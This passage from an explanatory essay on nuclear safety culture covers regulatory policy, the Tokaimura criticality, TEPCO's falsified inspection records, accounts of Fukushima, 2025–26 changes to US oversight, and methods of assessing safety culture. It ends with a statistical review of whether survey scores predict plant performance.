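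In June 2011 the NRC extended its expectations beyond reactors with its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, which applies to everyone who holds or seeks a licence from the agency and to suppliers of safety-related parts. It therefore covers hospitals that use radioactive materials as well as power companies. The NRC expects each of them to maintain a "positive safety culture" that suits the nature and complexity of its work. The statement lists nine traits, which are nearly the same as those that INPO adopted a year later.

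The statement is a policy, so the NRC cannot fine a company for lacking one of the traits. A binding rule has to be clear enough for an inspector to prove that someone has broken it. It would be hard to write such a rule about a questioning attitude, especially one that suited both a reactor and a hospital. If the NRC made the rule precise, companies could comply through paperwork alone, which INSAG had warned against in 1991. A rule would also have revived the worry about taking responsibility away from managers. The agency already had binding rules about conduct, which require companies to correct faults and forbid them to punish workers who report faults.

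### Tokaimura and the falsified records

Japan's regulators faced similar problems at about the same time. On 30 September 1999, three workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The licensed method used tall, narrow vessels, which let too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to start. Some years earlier, the company, JCO, had replaced part of this process with stainless-steel buckets without asking the government for permission, and had written the shortcut into its manual.

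This time the workers went further and poured the solution from the buckets into a wide tank. The limit for a batch was 2.4 kilograms of uranium. By the seventh bucket the tank held about 16 kilograms, and a chain reaction began. It continued on and off for about 20 hours. Two of the workers died of radiation sickness.

The workers did not know this could happen, and nobody at JCO had made sure they did. The government had missed the illegal manual, partly because the law did not require regular inspections of plants of this kind. In December 1999 the Japanese parliament changed the law to require these inspections and to protect nuclear workers who reported violations.

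The new protection soon failed. In July 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the Japanese government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Officials spent two years on the case, during which they gave TEPCO information that identified him. Engineers at other Japanese companies who heard about this would have had good reason to stay silent.

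In August 2002 the regulator announced 29 suspected cases in which TEPCO had falsified inspection records, mostly from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Many concerned cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel. It later emerged that staff had also pumped air into a containment building to make it pass a leak test. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

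TEPCO's engineers had judged that the cracks were harmless, and they may often have been right. But Japan had no accepted method for deciding whether a reactor could keep running with a small crack, so an honest report might have led to a long and expensive shutdown. The engineers therefore had a reason to hide what they found, and they could excuse doing so because they trusted their own judgement. After the scandal, the government introduced a method for assessing cracks and tightened its inspections. From 2007, its inspectors also evaluated what companies were doing to keep their safety culture from deteriorating, so safety culture was part of Japanese regulation more than three years before the Fukushima accident.

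### Two explanations of Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply to Fukushima Daiichi. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, whose main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled nearly all the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

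In 2008, using a government study of earthquake risk, TEPCO engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. Managers doubted the figure, asked a society of civil engineers to study the method, and built no new defences. TEPCO reported the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the Fukushima accident. Its 2012 report called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it knew less about the plants than the companies did. The industry used both weaknesses to delay or weaken new requirements, and in the commission's view it had in effect captured its regulator.

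The foreword to the IAEA's 2015 report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident cited as a major factor the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". Plant operators accepted the assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. This is close to what Schein meant by an underlying assumption.

If the regulator was captive, the remedy is to make it independent and give it more expertise. But if everyone sincerely believed that the plants were safe, an independent regulator might believe it too. The 15.7-metre estimate fits the commission's account better, since the people who calculated it can't have found such a disaster entirely unthinkable. However, managers who already felt sure of the plant would have found the estimate easier to doubt.

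TEPCO's own 2012 review suggests that the company's assurances to the public became a reason not to prepare for a severe accident. TEPCO had told people that such an accident would not happen, and it feared that adding protection against one would make them think the existing plants were unsafe and would encourage lawsuits. The regulator had made similar assurances and had the same reason not to ask about preparations.

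Kurokawa offered a third explanation in the preface to the English version of the commission's report. He called the disaster "Made in Japan" and traced its fundamental causes to national habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same.

Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility. National culture also can't explain why one Japanese company prepared for a large tsunami and another did not. The Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami there was about as high, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground after an engineer insisted on it. Nor can Japanese habits of obedience explain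 why staff at Davis-Besse, in the United States, restarted a reactor with rust on its lid. The habits Kurokawa described may have made it harder for TEPCO's engineers to press their case, but the regulator's position inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power is a more specific cause, and one that a government can change. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

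### The regulator's own safety culture

INSAG said in 1991 that regulators need a safety culture too, but for years most guidance was about companies. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, took up the subject in policy papers around 2000. According to Alexander, the agency argued that a regulator should model a strong safety culture as well as evaluate the safety culture of others.

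In 2016, after Fukushima, the agency published *The Safety Culture of an Effective Nuclear Regulatory Body*. It calls for leadership for safety at every level of the regulator, personal responsibility among all staff, open communication, a systematic view of safety, and continuous learning and self-assessment. In a passage that Lochbaum quotes, it says that regulators strongly influence the safety culture of the companies they oversee and should treat safety culture "as a matter of self-reflection". For instance, a regulator that only looks for violations may teach companies to aim only for compliance, and one that ignores its own inspectors can miss problems they have seen.

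Lochbaum applied this idea to the NRC and found that many of its staff reported the same fears that it criticised at power plants.

| Organization and year | What staff reported |
|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | 7 per cent could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation |
| San Onofre, 2010 | Nearly 25 per cent of those interviewed believed that managers would retaliate against people who took concerns to the NRC |
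| NRC, 2012 | 39 per cent did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal |
| NRC, 2015 | 13 per cent could not report a suspected violation of law or rules without fear of reprisal, up from 8 per cent in 2010 |

NRC staff can formally disagree by refusing to sign a document, which the agency calls non-concurrence, or by filing a "differing professional opinion" against a decision. In 2013, 53 per cent of staff said their colleagues would not use non-concurrence to raise a concern. Of those who had used it that year, 75 per cent felt it had harmed their next performance appraisal.

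These figures are worrying but not strictly comparable. The surveys asked different questions in different years, and the wording probably explains much of the change from 39 to 13 per cent. The people who refused to sign documents were describing their own disputes, and Lochbaum does not say how many there were. His argument still holds, because the NRC had intervened at power plants when much smaller shares of the workforce reported fear, so by its own standard it had reason to investigate itself. Three-quarters of its senior and middle managers had a positive opinion of the procedures for disagreement, compared with less than half of its workers.

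### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC has since changed its oversight of safety culture in several ways.

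In January 2026 the Commission replaced the 23 possible causes of a finding with the three broad areas (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Inspectors will note, for example, that a problem concerned human performance, without specifying whether poor training or a bad procedure caused it. The staff had argued that choosing among 23 labels was subjective and took too much time. Companies lose some detail about what to fix, but the change is less drastic than the drop from 23 to three suggests, because themes had appeared twice as often at the level of the broad areas as at the level of individual causes.

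Some people in the industry wanted the NRC to abolish the programme. NRC staff advised against this because the programme was the only part of the oversight process that tracked safety culture. They also cited an internal review in which plants with themes were more likely to decline afterwards.

The Commission also decided to stop adding up white findings, which indicate low to moderate risk. Previously, three of them in one area of performance could trigger the inspection in which the NRC makes its own assessment of whether safety culture contributed. The immediate effect is small because no plant had reached that stage through white findings alone since 2015. But the change removes a warning system for plants with many moderate problems and no large one.

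In March 2026 the Commission approved a second set of changes, which cuts routine inspection at a typical site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes the changes. Every two years, a team used to examine how well each plant found and corrected its own problems, which Davis-Besse had failed to do. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant, will now examine this in smaller samples. The staff pointed out that such inspections had produced 972 findings in ten years, 12 of them white, and that the two-yearly team had found none of the 12. Resident inspectors will still check whether workers feel free to raise concerns, and regional managers can still send a team if they see signs of trouble.

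The change to how inspectors document minor problems may matter most, though it is the least conspicuous. They will formally document a minor problem only if it had an actual effect, such as putting safety equipment out of action. Companies must still correct the problems that go undocumented. But the NRC identifies safety culture themes by counting documented findings, and its staff acknowledged that there would be fewer of them. In January the Commission had already asked the staff to reconsider the thresholds or find another objective test. If the staff keep the current thresholds, the programme could remain in place but almost never identify a theme.

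The sign-off sheet for this proposal shows that the NRC's Midwest office, whose region includes Davis-Besse, refused to concur. The NRC has not published the office's objection, which concerned the documentation of minor problems.

Reformers have a reasonable case for fewer inspections. Over 25 years, the number of events that might have led to an accident fell by about 60 per cent and emergency shutdowns fell by about half, while inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size our oversight program" (Nuclear News, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). But inspections may have helped produce the good record. The NRC also had a high opinion of Davis-Besse when it sent its inspectors elsewhere. NRC staff listed among the plan's disadvantages that inspectors might miss hidden faults or notice a decline later. The staff intend to review the results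 by December 2028.

In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf object to the wider programme of reform. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is putting pressure on governments to approve reactors too fast, and that safety culture is one of the protections likely to suffer. They see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms meant to supply their data centres. A company in a hurry for power might accept an operator whose organization is not ready to run a reactor. They also object that the White House now reviews the rules of a formerly independent regulator. In June 2025 the president dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that Hanson had spoken out for the agency's independence. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President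 Obama, told ProPublica that "the safety culture is under threat".

Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency* that Macfarlane has also compared the American reforms with Japan before Fukushima, where the government let the industry inspect itself. The comparison is only partly fair, since the NRC still keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power reactor site, but regulators in both countries have faced political pressure to help the industry grow.

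Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, replies that the NRC must be independent of the industry but was never wholly independent of the rest of the government. Other reformers want smaller changes. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) called for "narrowly targeted adjustments rather than sweeping change". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wanted the NRC to hear differing views from its staff, but to spend effort on each in proportion to its importance for safety. That is sensible if managers can tell early which objections are important, but at Davis-Besse they could not.

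The NRC has lost many experienced people. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a report by federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office, as described in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Most of the people the auditors consulted were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. According to the same article, the agency approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, well ahead of schedule. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the departures were affecting the agency's culture and raising concerns about burnout, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

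It is too early to know whether any of this has made plants less safe, but the NRC can still detect when workers are afraid to raise concerns. The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the agency warned Holtec, which is trying to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, about a "chilled work environment" in two departments. Employees there hesitated to use every available channel to raise concerns because they feared retaliation. One of the departments was quality assurance, which is responsible for finding mistakes in other people's work. The NRC had found a similar problem among the plant's security staff in 2013, under a previous owner, and Lochbaum wrote in 2017 that such interventions had brought lasting improvement. This time the agency reported no violations and allowed Holtec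 to retrieve a fuel assembly that had tipped over in the reactor.

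## How a plant's safety culture is assessed

An employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to admit it to the manager who might retaliate. An assessment's result therefore depends a good deal on who asks the questions and who reads the answers. Companies assess their own plants, hire consultants or invite the IAEA, and the NRC also assesses American plants that perform very badly. Most assessors use questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and documents.

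*A Literature Review of Safety Culture* (Cole, Stevens-Adams and Wenner, 2013), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, found no standard method of assessment. It also found no defined way to reach an overall judgment of an organization that scores high on some dimensions of safety culture and low on others.

### The main kinds of assessment

Soon after INSAG-4 came out in 1991, people began asking whether anyone could use it to assess a particular organization. The IAEA responded with a service called the Assessment of Safety Culture in Organizations Team (ASCOT). The IAEA's *ASCOT Guidelines* (1996) took the questions in INSAG-4's appendix and added "guide questions" for following them up and "key indicators", or signs of a sound safety culture. For instance, INSAG had asked whether staff could give examples of what the company's safety policy meant. An ASCOT reviewer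 could then ask whether they had ever quoted the policy in a meeting, or what it stopped them from doing.

Reviewers normally began at the regulator's office, moved to company headquarters and then spent most of their time at the plant. There they walked round looking for leaks, bad lighting and rubbish, read the logbooks and the lists of outstanding defects, and then interviewed people. When the files showed that an audit had taken place, for example, reviewers asked whether staff had thought the auditors competent and whether managers had made time to talk to the auditors. The answers helped to distinguish a useful audit from one that the plant carried out only because the rules required it. Reviewers gave no scores and did not compare plants.

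According to the IAEA, the Safety Culture Assessment Review Team, a service based on the agency's safety standards, later replaced ASCOT. The agency was also shifting its focus from indicators towards a deeper understanding of organizational culture. By 2016 it was assessing safety culture as part of its Operational Safety Review Team missions to plants. That year it also published a method for organizations to assess themselves.

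The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) sets out nine steps, from preparing the organization to carrying out improvements. The main difference from ASCOT is that the team describes the culture before comparing it with any standard. The IAEA wanted organizations to treat the exercise as a chance to learn, because looking for faults tends to make people defensive. However, a company that doesn't compare itself with others may become complacent.

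American companies have their own system. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, INPO required plants to carry out self-assessments. The *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Process Manual* (2009), part of a joint industry initiative, used INPO's principles as its standard. In 2010 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published guidance on assessing safety culture continuously. Under the industry's process, a site panel reviews inspection results, safety culture assessments and industry evaluations, and reports to the site's leaders every quarter. The panel can notice trends between full assessments, as long as people keep reporting problems.

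The NRC normally leaves assessing safety culture to the companies, but it can ask a company to arrange an independent assessment. Under the NRC's *Independent Safety Culture Assessment Followup* (2025), inspectors then review the assessors' method, hear from staff directly, and decide whether the company's corrective actions are sufficient. At the plants with the worst performance, the company has usually hired outside assessors before the NRC's inspection begins. The NRC evaluates their work and then does its own assessment.

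US reactors seldom perform badly enough to require a safety culture assessment. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second, so none required one on those grounds.

| Assessment | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|
| ASCOT review | The hosts, and outsiders only after the host country released the report | The hosts; the IAEA could only make suggestions |
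| IAEA self-assessment | Managers first, then staff and contractors | The organization's managers, preferably with their staff |
| Independent assessment in an IAEA mission | The plant and the government that invited the mission | The plant and its regulator; the IAEA can only recommend |
| American industry assessment and monitoring | Site leaders, with periodic briefings on oversight for senior executives and the board | The company |
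| NRC's own assessment | The company and the NRC, which normally publishes its inspection reports | The company, under pressure from the NRC, which can fine it for violations or keep the reactor shut |

The NRC sometimes sees the American companies' results. When it makes its own assessment, it asks for safety culture assessments from the previous five years and a year of the monitoring panel's minutes. Good managers may accept that the regulator could read a frank record of their company's weaknesses, but this gives others a reason to keep the wording mild.

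### Choosing the team

Senior managers commission a self-assessment, as the IAEA now requires, and decide its scope, including whether contractors and company headquarters take part. This gives them a lot of influence over an assessment that covers their own conduct. If headquarters has cut the repair budget and the managers leave headquarters out, the team may find that maintenance workers are demoralised but not learn why. The IAEA wants managers to involve the unions early and to appoint a senior manager to support the team. It warns them against commissioning the work and then leaving it all to a safety culture department.

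A typical team has 8 to 12 members from different levels and functions, including at least one specialist in safety culture. Members who are engineers or mechanics have to learn how to interview people, run a group discussion and record what they hear without judging it. The IAEA looks for people who have no agenda of their own and whose colleagues trust them to keep a confidence. Members who work at the plant know its jargon and which meetings matter. A technician may be more open with them than with a stranger, or may hold back because they will still be working together next year.

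Insiders also share the plant's assumptions. If everyone on the team has walked past the same leaking valve for years, they may not think it worth writing down. The IAEA suggests including independent assessors in the first several assessments to reduce this bias.

Wahlström worried that international reviewers would judge a plant too much from the viewpoint of their own culture. He recommended review teams that combine insiders with outsiders, and technical experts with human factors specialists. But even a mixed team can share a belief held across the whole industry, as in Japan before the Fukushima accident.

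### Collecting the evidence

Questionnaires are the easiest way to reach everybody. The team can use them to compare departments and repeat the same questions a few years later. But the results can look more precise than they are, and the IAEA warns that a response rate below 70 per cent can make them less valid. Bad wording can also make them less valid. For example, an employee whose supervisor listens politely and then does nothing has no sensible way to answer the statement "My supervisor listens to concerns and acts on them."

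The NRC does not use surveys in its own assessments, but its 2025 guidance explains how assessors should judge a survey that a company has run. They check whether the company tested the questions beforehand, whether the night shift could take part, and whether managers stayed in the room after introducing the survey. They also ask staff what they thought of the survey.

Anonymous answers can still identify people. To compare groups, the assessment team has to ask for each employee's department, and perhaps for shift and length of service. If only one electrician on the night shift has worked at the plant for more than 20 years, her answers to those three questions identify her. Employees who notice this may give bland answers or throw the questionnaire away, and the team will then learn little about the employees who are most afraid.

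Interviews let the team ask why, but they are not anonymous, and staff may suspect that the interviewer represents management. Some people also use them to air old grievances. The NRC counts low morale as evidence about safety culture only if it contributes significantly to a weakness, and it does not rely on what a single person said unless other sources confirm it.

Focus groups take less time per person, and one participant's story often prompts another's. But participants hear each other's answers, and one or two people can dominate. The NRC's assessors promise to destroy their records of who took part and, as far as possible, not to attribute remarks. They also warn that someone who describes an event only they were involved in may be recognisable in the inspection report. The guidance advises against focus groups when the subject is sensitive or participants worry about confidentiality,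 so they are a poor way to investigate fear of retaliation.

Participants at the IAEA's 2016 conference cautioned that a group's silence does not mean agreement, because people may withhold objections out of fear or deference to age and authority.

If managers choose who takes part, they can send the satisfied employees, even without meaning to, because the people who are easiest to spare are seldom the ones struggling with a backlog. The NRC therefore selects people at random from staff lists. It aims to interview about 20 per cent of workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the original problem, about 10 per cent in the other main groups, and all the heads of those groups. Assessors check who has turned up, question any substitutes, and ask supervisors to leave a group meant for workers.

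Coaching is possible even with random selection. ASCOT made it easier, because the hosts were supposed to read INSAG-4 and the guidelines before the visit, so they saw both the questions and the signs of a good answer. This probably did little harm in a service that the IAEA described as an exchange of experience, but it matters more in an inspection.

ScottMadden's *PSEG Case Study Responding to Regulatory Findings* (2013), a consultancy's account of its own work, describes a campaign of "preparedness" messages at an American nuclear station before an NRC inspection. The inspectors later praised the staff's participation and energy in focus groups. The station avoided a tougher inspection that the consultancy estimated would have cost $100–200 million to prepare for. Preparing staff for an inspection need not mean coaching their answers, but a company with that much money at stake has a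 strong reason to care about the impression its staff make.

Asking for examples is a useful safeguard because assessors can check them. If someone really stopped a job last month to recheck a reading, the records should contain some trace of it.

Observation shows how people work rather than how they describe their work, although they may behave better when an assessor is present. The NRC's assessors watch up to 25 instances of a common activity, such as the handover between shifts, and use a checklist of no more than 15 items. They can count how often supervisors mention deadlines and how often they mention nuclear safety. Assessors may also trace one event, such as a disciplinary case, through interviews and documents. This can reveal how managers reached a decision, but a single case cannot represent the whole plant.

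Most of the documents date from before the assessment, so nobody wrote them to impress the assessors. Besides policies, the NRC asks for the minutes of budget meetings, a sample of staff appraisals and the basis for managers' bonuses, which help show what the company rewards. The IAEA cautions that documents a company wrote mainly to satisfy outsiders may be a poor guide to how its people think.

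### Combining the findings

In the IAEA's method, the team analyses each source separately before looking for patterns and contradictions across all five. Members draft their themes independently so that the first confident opinion does not sway the others. At this stage they describe what they found without judging it. For example, they might write that mechanics tell their supervisor about small faults but do not write them down, rather than that mechanics lack a questioning attitude, which may be wrong. An assessor who starts from a list of desirable traits will tend to look for evidence about those traits and miss whatever is not on the list.

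The team completes the description before comparing it with a standard. The 2016 guide uses five characteristics from earlier IAEA guidance, while American companies have used INPO's principles and traits. An IAEA adviser quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* said such differences could make assessment harder.

The NRC instead starts with its list of traits and the failures that prompted the inspection. At least two assessors examine each trait independently, using at least two methods. The NRC calls an insight valid if the methods agree and reliable if the assessors agree. These checks protect a plant from one assessor's prejudice, but not from a prejudice that the assessors share.

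No method can fully describe a culture. Branch and Olson concluded in a study for the NRC, *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (2011), that some of the most powerful parts of a culture are hard to see in people's behaviour and that individuals do not describe them reliably. Schein called these parts underlying assumptions. The IAEA accepts that the assessment team's account is an interpretation and that other people at the plant may dispute it.

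### An invented plant

As a hypothetical example, a plant surveys its 600 staff about safety on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| | Staff | Replies | Response rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 100 | 38 | 38% | 3.2 |
| All other departments | 500 | 420 | 84% | 4.2 |
| Whole plant | 600 | 458 | 76% | 4.1 |

A plant manager who reads only the bottom row will be pleased with the high mean and the response rate above 70 per cent, but will miss the low score in maintenance. Maintenance has a sixth of the staff but supplied only a twelfth of the replies, so its score hardly affects the mean. Even if all 100 maintenance workers had replied and given the lowest possible score, the plant's mean would still have been about 3.6, well above the middle of the scale.

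The figure of 3.2 is also unreliable, because 62 of the 100 did not reply. If they had all answered 5, the department's mean would have been 4.3, and if they had all answered 1, it would have been 1.8. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot show where the true mean falls between them, or why so many people did not reply. The form may have arrived during a refuelling shutdown, when maintenance crews were working long shifts. Or people may have feared that someone would recognise their answers, or remembered that nothing changed after the last survey.

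The team therefore randomly selects 20 maintenance workers and 50 people from other departments, roughly the NRC's proportions, and interviews them. Fourteen of the 20 maintenance workers say they no longer write up small faults, because the reports come back marked "closed" when nobody has repaired anything. Two say they are afraid of their supervisor. The plant's records show that overdue repairs to safety equipment have risen from 60 to 110 in 18 months, while new fault reports from maintenance have fallen by a third.

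Each trend in the records could have an innocent explanation. A shortage of spare parts could delay repairs, and fewer reports could mean fewer faults. So the team checks the equipment described in 40 closed reports. In 12 cases nobody has made the repair. The team also learns that the department has been meeting its target of closing every report within 30 days.

The team may now conclude that many maintenance workers expect a written report to achieve nothing, that they have good reason to, and that the target probably makes matters worse. The interviews, the records and the equipment all support these conclusions. Under the American traits, the plant has a weakness in identifying and resolving problems.

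The team cannot conclude that the 62 people who did not reply agree with their colleagues, or that fear is widespread when only two people mentioned it. It also cannot assume that the rest of the plant is sound because it scored 4.2, since control-room staff may be content with a pump that they wrongly believe someone has repaired. The team cannot say how likely an accident is either, because whether such findings predict safety is a separate question.

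The NRC is most concerned when senior managers act against its expectations, or when several traits are weak in most groups or in a critical one such as maintenance. The evidence here concerns one trait in one department. An NRC team would probably investigate further, and it would make sense to start with the managers who set the target.

### From findings to repairs

The team normally presents its findings to managers in a workshop. With the team's help, the managers then discuss them with everyone else, including shift workers and contractors. If assessors see something dangerous while collecting evidence, they have to raise it immediately. The IAEA encourages them to quote staff in the report, but not in a way that identifies anyone, because people would then talk less freely next time. At the invented plant, for example, the report would have to leave out a remark about "the pump I repaired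 twice in March".

The IAEA wants the assessment report to describe problems without prescribing solutions, so that staff can help find them. It warns that managers may fall back on more training and procedures, or explain away results that surprise them. A course on questioning attitudes would not help maintenance workers who have already spotted the faults.

Branch and Olson give better advice for such a case. They say a plant should establish where a problem lies and why it occurs, work out how each proposed action would change what people do, and check afterwards whether that change happened. The invented plant might drop the 30-day target and let the person who reported a fault confirm the repair. Branch and Olson also found that attempts to change an established organization frequently fail, so the later check matters. The IAEA recommends a follow-up after 6 to 18 months and a comprehensive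 assessment typically every two to three years.

Managers can spoil the next assessment by making the score a goal. If they promise the board that maintenance will score 3.8 on the survey, supervisors can reach that score by having the pumps repaired or by letting staff know that low scores cause trouble for the department. The survey results may look the same either way. Wahlström saw this danger in 1995 and advised plants to be ready to change their indicators at regular intervals. But a plant that changes its survey questions can no longer compare the new answers with the previous ones.

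The IAEA also advises against using the results to grade organizations against one another. At the invented plant, more fault reports might be an early sign of progress, but a manager who saw only the quarterly figures could easily think the safety culture was getting worse.

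## Whether assessed safety culture predicts safety performance

American nuclear plants whose staff rate the safety culture highly tend to have somewhat fewer shutdowns and other problems, both in the year of the survey and in the next. The evidence comes mostly from one study and concerns everyday faults rather than major accidents. When Sorensen reviewed the research for the NRC in 2002, evidence about chemical plants was easier to find than evidence about nuclear ones. In 2013 Cole and colleagues still called the link between safety culture and performance "tenuous at best". They thought existing assessments described how employees saw their workplace at one moment but were poor at predicting what would happen there.

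### A survey of 63 American sites

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used an INPO survey that covered 63 sites, or 97 per cent of operating US plants. Koves worked at INPO, and Morrow and Barnes at the NRC. The study had the access to plants that the NRC's abandoned research of the 1980s and 1990s had lacked.

In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly selected people at each site received an invitation to rate 110 statements online from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Of the 6,333 people invited, 48 per cent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The researchers used half the answers to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and the other half to check those groups. They kept 60 statements in nine groups, which they called factors: management commitment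 to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, prioritizing safety, and training quality.

The plants' scores did not differ much. The average was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree", and the published statistics imply that only about 6 per cent of the variation in individual answers was between sites; the rest was among colleagues at the same site. With 46 people per site, the site averages were still reliable enough to compare.

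Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average with 11 measures of performance that the NRC and INPO collect. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not rise and fall together. Higher values on all 11 measures mean worse performance, so the correlations should be negative if a better safety culture goes with better performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two things have in common, which is about 14 per cent for a correlation of −0.37.

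| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cross-cutting cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concerned human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those findings that concerned finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
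| Formal cross-cutting issues declared by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Electricity production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The asterisks mark correlations that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Six measures had significant correlations in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three did in both years: shutdowns, findings about fixing problems, and chemical impurities.

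Some factors correlated with performance more strongly than others. Where staff saw less of a questioning attitude, more people took concerns to the NRC, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but the correlation almost disappeared in 2011, at −0.09. Personal responsibility was nearly useless as a predictor. People seldom admit to lacking the personal dedication that INSAG-3 had put at the centre of safety culture, and almost everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their job. The average score of 6.54 out of 7 left little room for differences between plants.

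### How much the correlations prove

With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20. Morrow and colleagues expected correlations of only 0.20 to 0.30. A study of this size has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 and a two-in-three chance of detecting one of 0.30. A non-significant result therefore does not show that there is no relationship, and a measure's correlation can be significant one year and not the next without any real change at the plants.

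Running many tests creates the opposite problem, since ten independent tests have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Morrow and colleagues calculated 220 correlations by comparing the overall score and each of the nine factors with 11 measures in two years. If safety culture were unrelated to performance, about 11 of the 220 would be expected to be statistically significant, but more than 90 were. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the factors overlap heavily, but 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were also significant, where chance would produce about one. Chance may explain some of the weaker results, but not the whole pattern.

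The researchers also tested how well all nine factors together accounted for each measure. For 2011, the factors explained 48 per cent of the variation in concerns reported to the NRC and 27 per cent of the variation in chemical impurities. The results for the other nine measures that year were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. These percentages overstate how much the factors explain, because with 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 15 per cent of the variation on average. For four of the 11 measures in 2011, the real factors explained less than that.

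It is also hard to tell what causes what. The survey took place in mid-2010, but the 2010 figures cover the whole year, so some of the shutdowns happened before it. Staff at a plant that had shut down three times that spring would have had good reason to give its training a low score. The 2011 figures avoid this problem, but a plant with worn-out pumps may perform badly in both 2010 and 2011 whatever its culture, and its staff may be unhappy about the pumps. A stricter test would be whether adding the survey results improves a forecast based on the plant's 2010 record alone. Morrow and colleagues did not try this.

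Some of the measures are not fully independent of the survey either. The concerns that reach the NRC come largely from the same workforce that answered it, and the cross-cutting causes are inspectors' judgements about safety culture. Chemical impurities and shutdowns are better evidence because they depend less on anyone's opinion of the plant.

Morrow and colleagues said that a single survey could not establish cause. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), in a paper for a conference on nuclear waste, less cautiously cited the Morrow study as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture improves. But the study compared different plants and did not follow any plant while its culture improved.

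More recent nuclear evidence is limited. In the NRC review that staff cited in 2025, plants with safety culture themes were more likely to decline afterwards. But a theme is a count of inspection findings, so the review may show only that plants with many problems go on to have more. King and Hammond's *Interpretive Guide* (2023) accompanies a study of safety culture and performance indicators among contractors who clean up American nuclear waste. Cleaning up waste involves different hazards from running a reactor, so the study's results could not simply replace a repeat of the 2010 survey.

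### Injuries in other industries

Researchers have studied safety climate in other industries for much longer, and Morrow and colleagues summarise three analyses that pool the results of earlier studies. Beus and others (2010) found an average correlation of −0.24 between an organization's safety climate and its injury rate across 11 studies. Christian and others (2009) found −0.39 across six. Clarke (2006) found a link of 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and 0.35 in six that measured the climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

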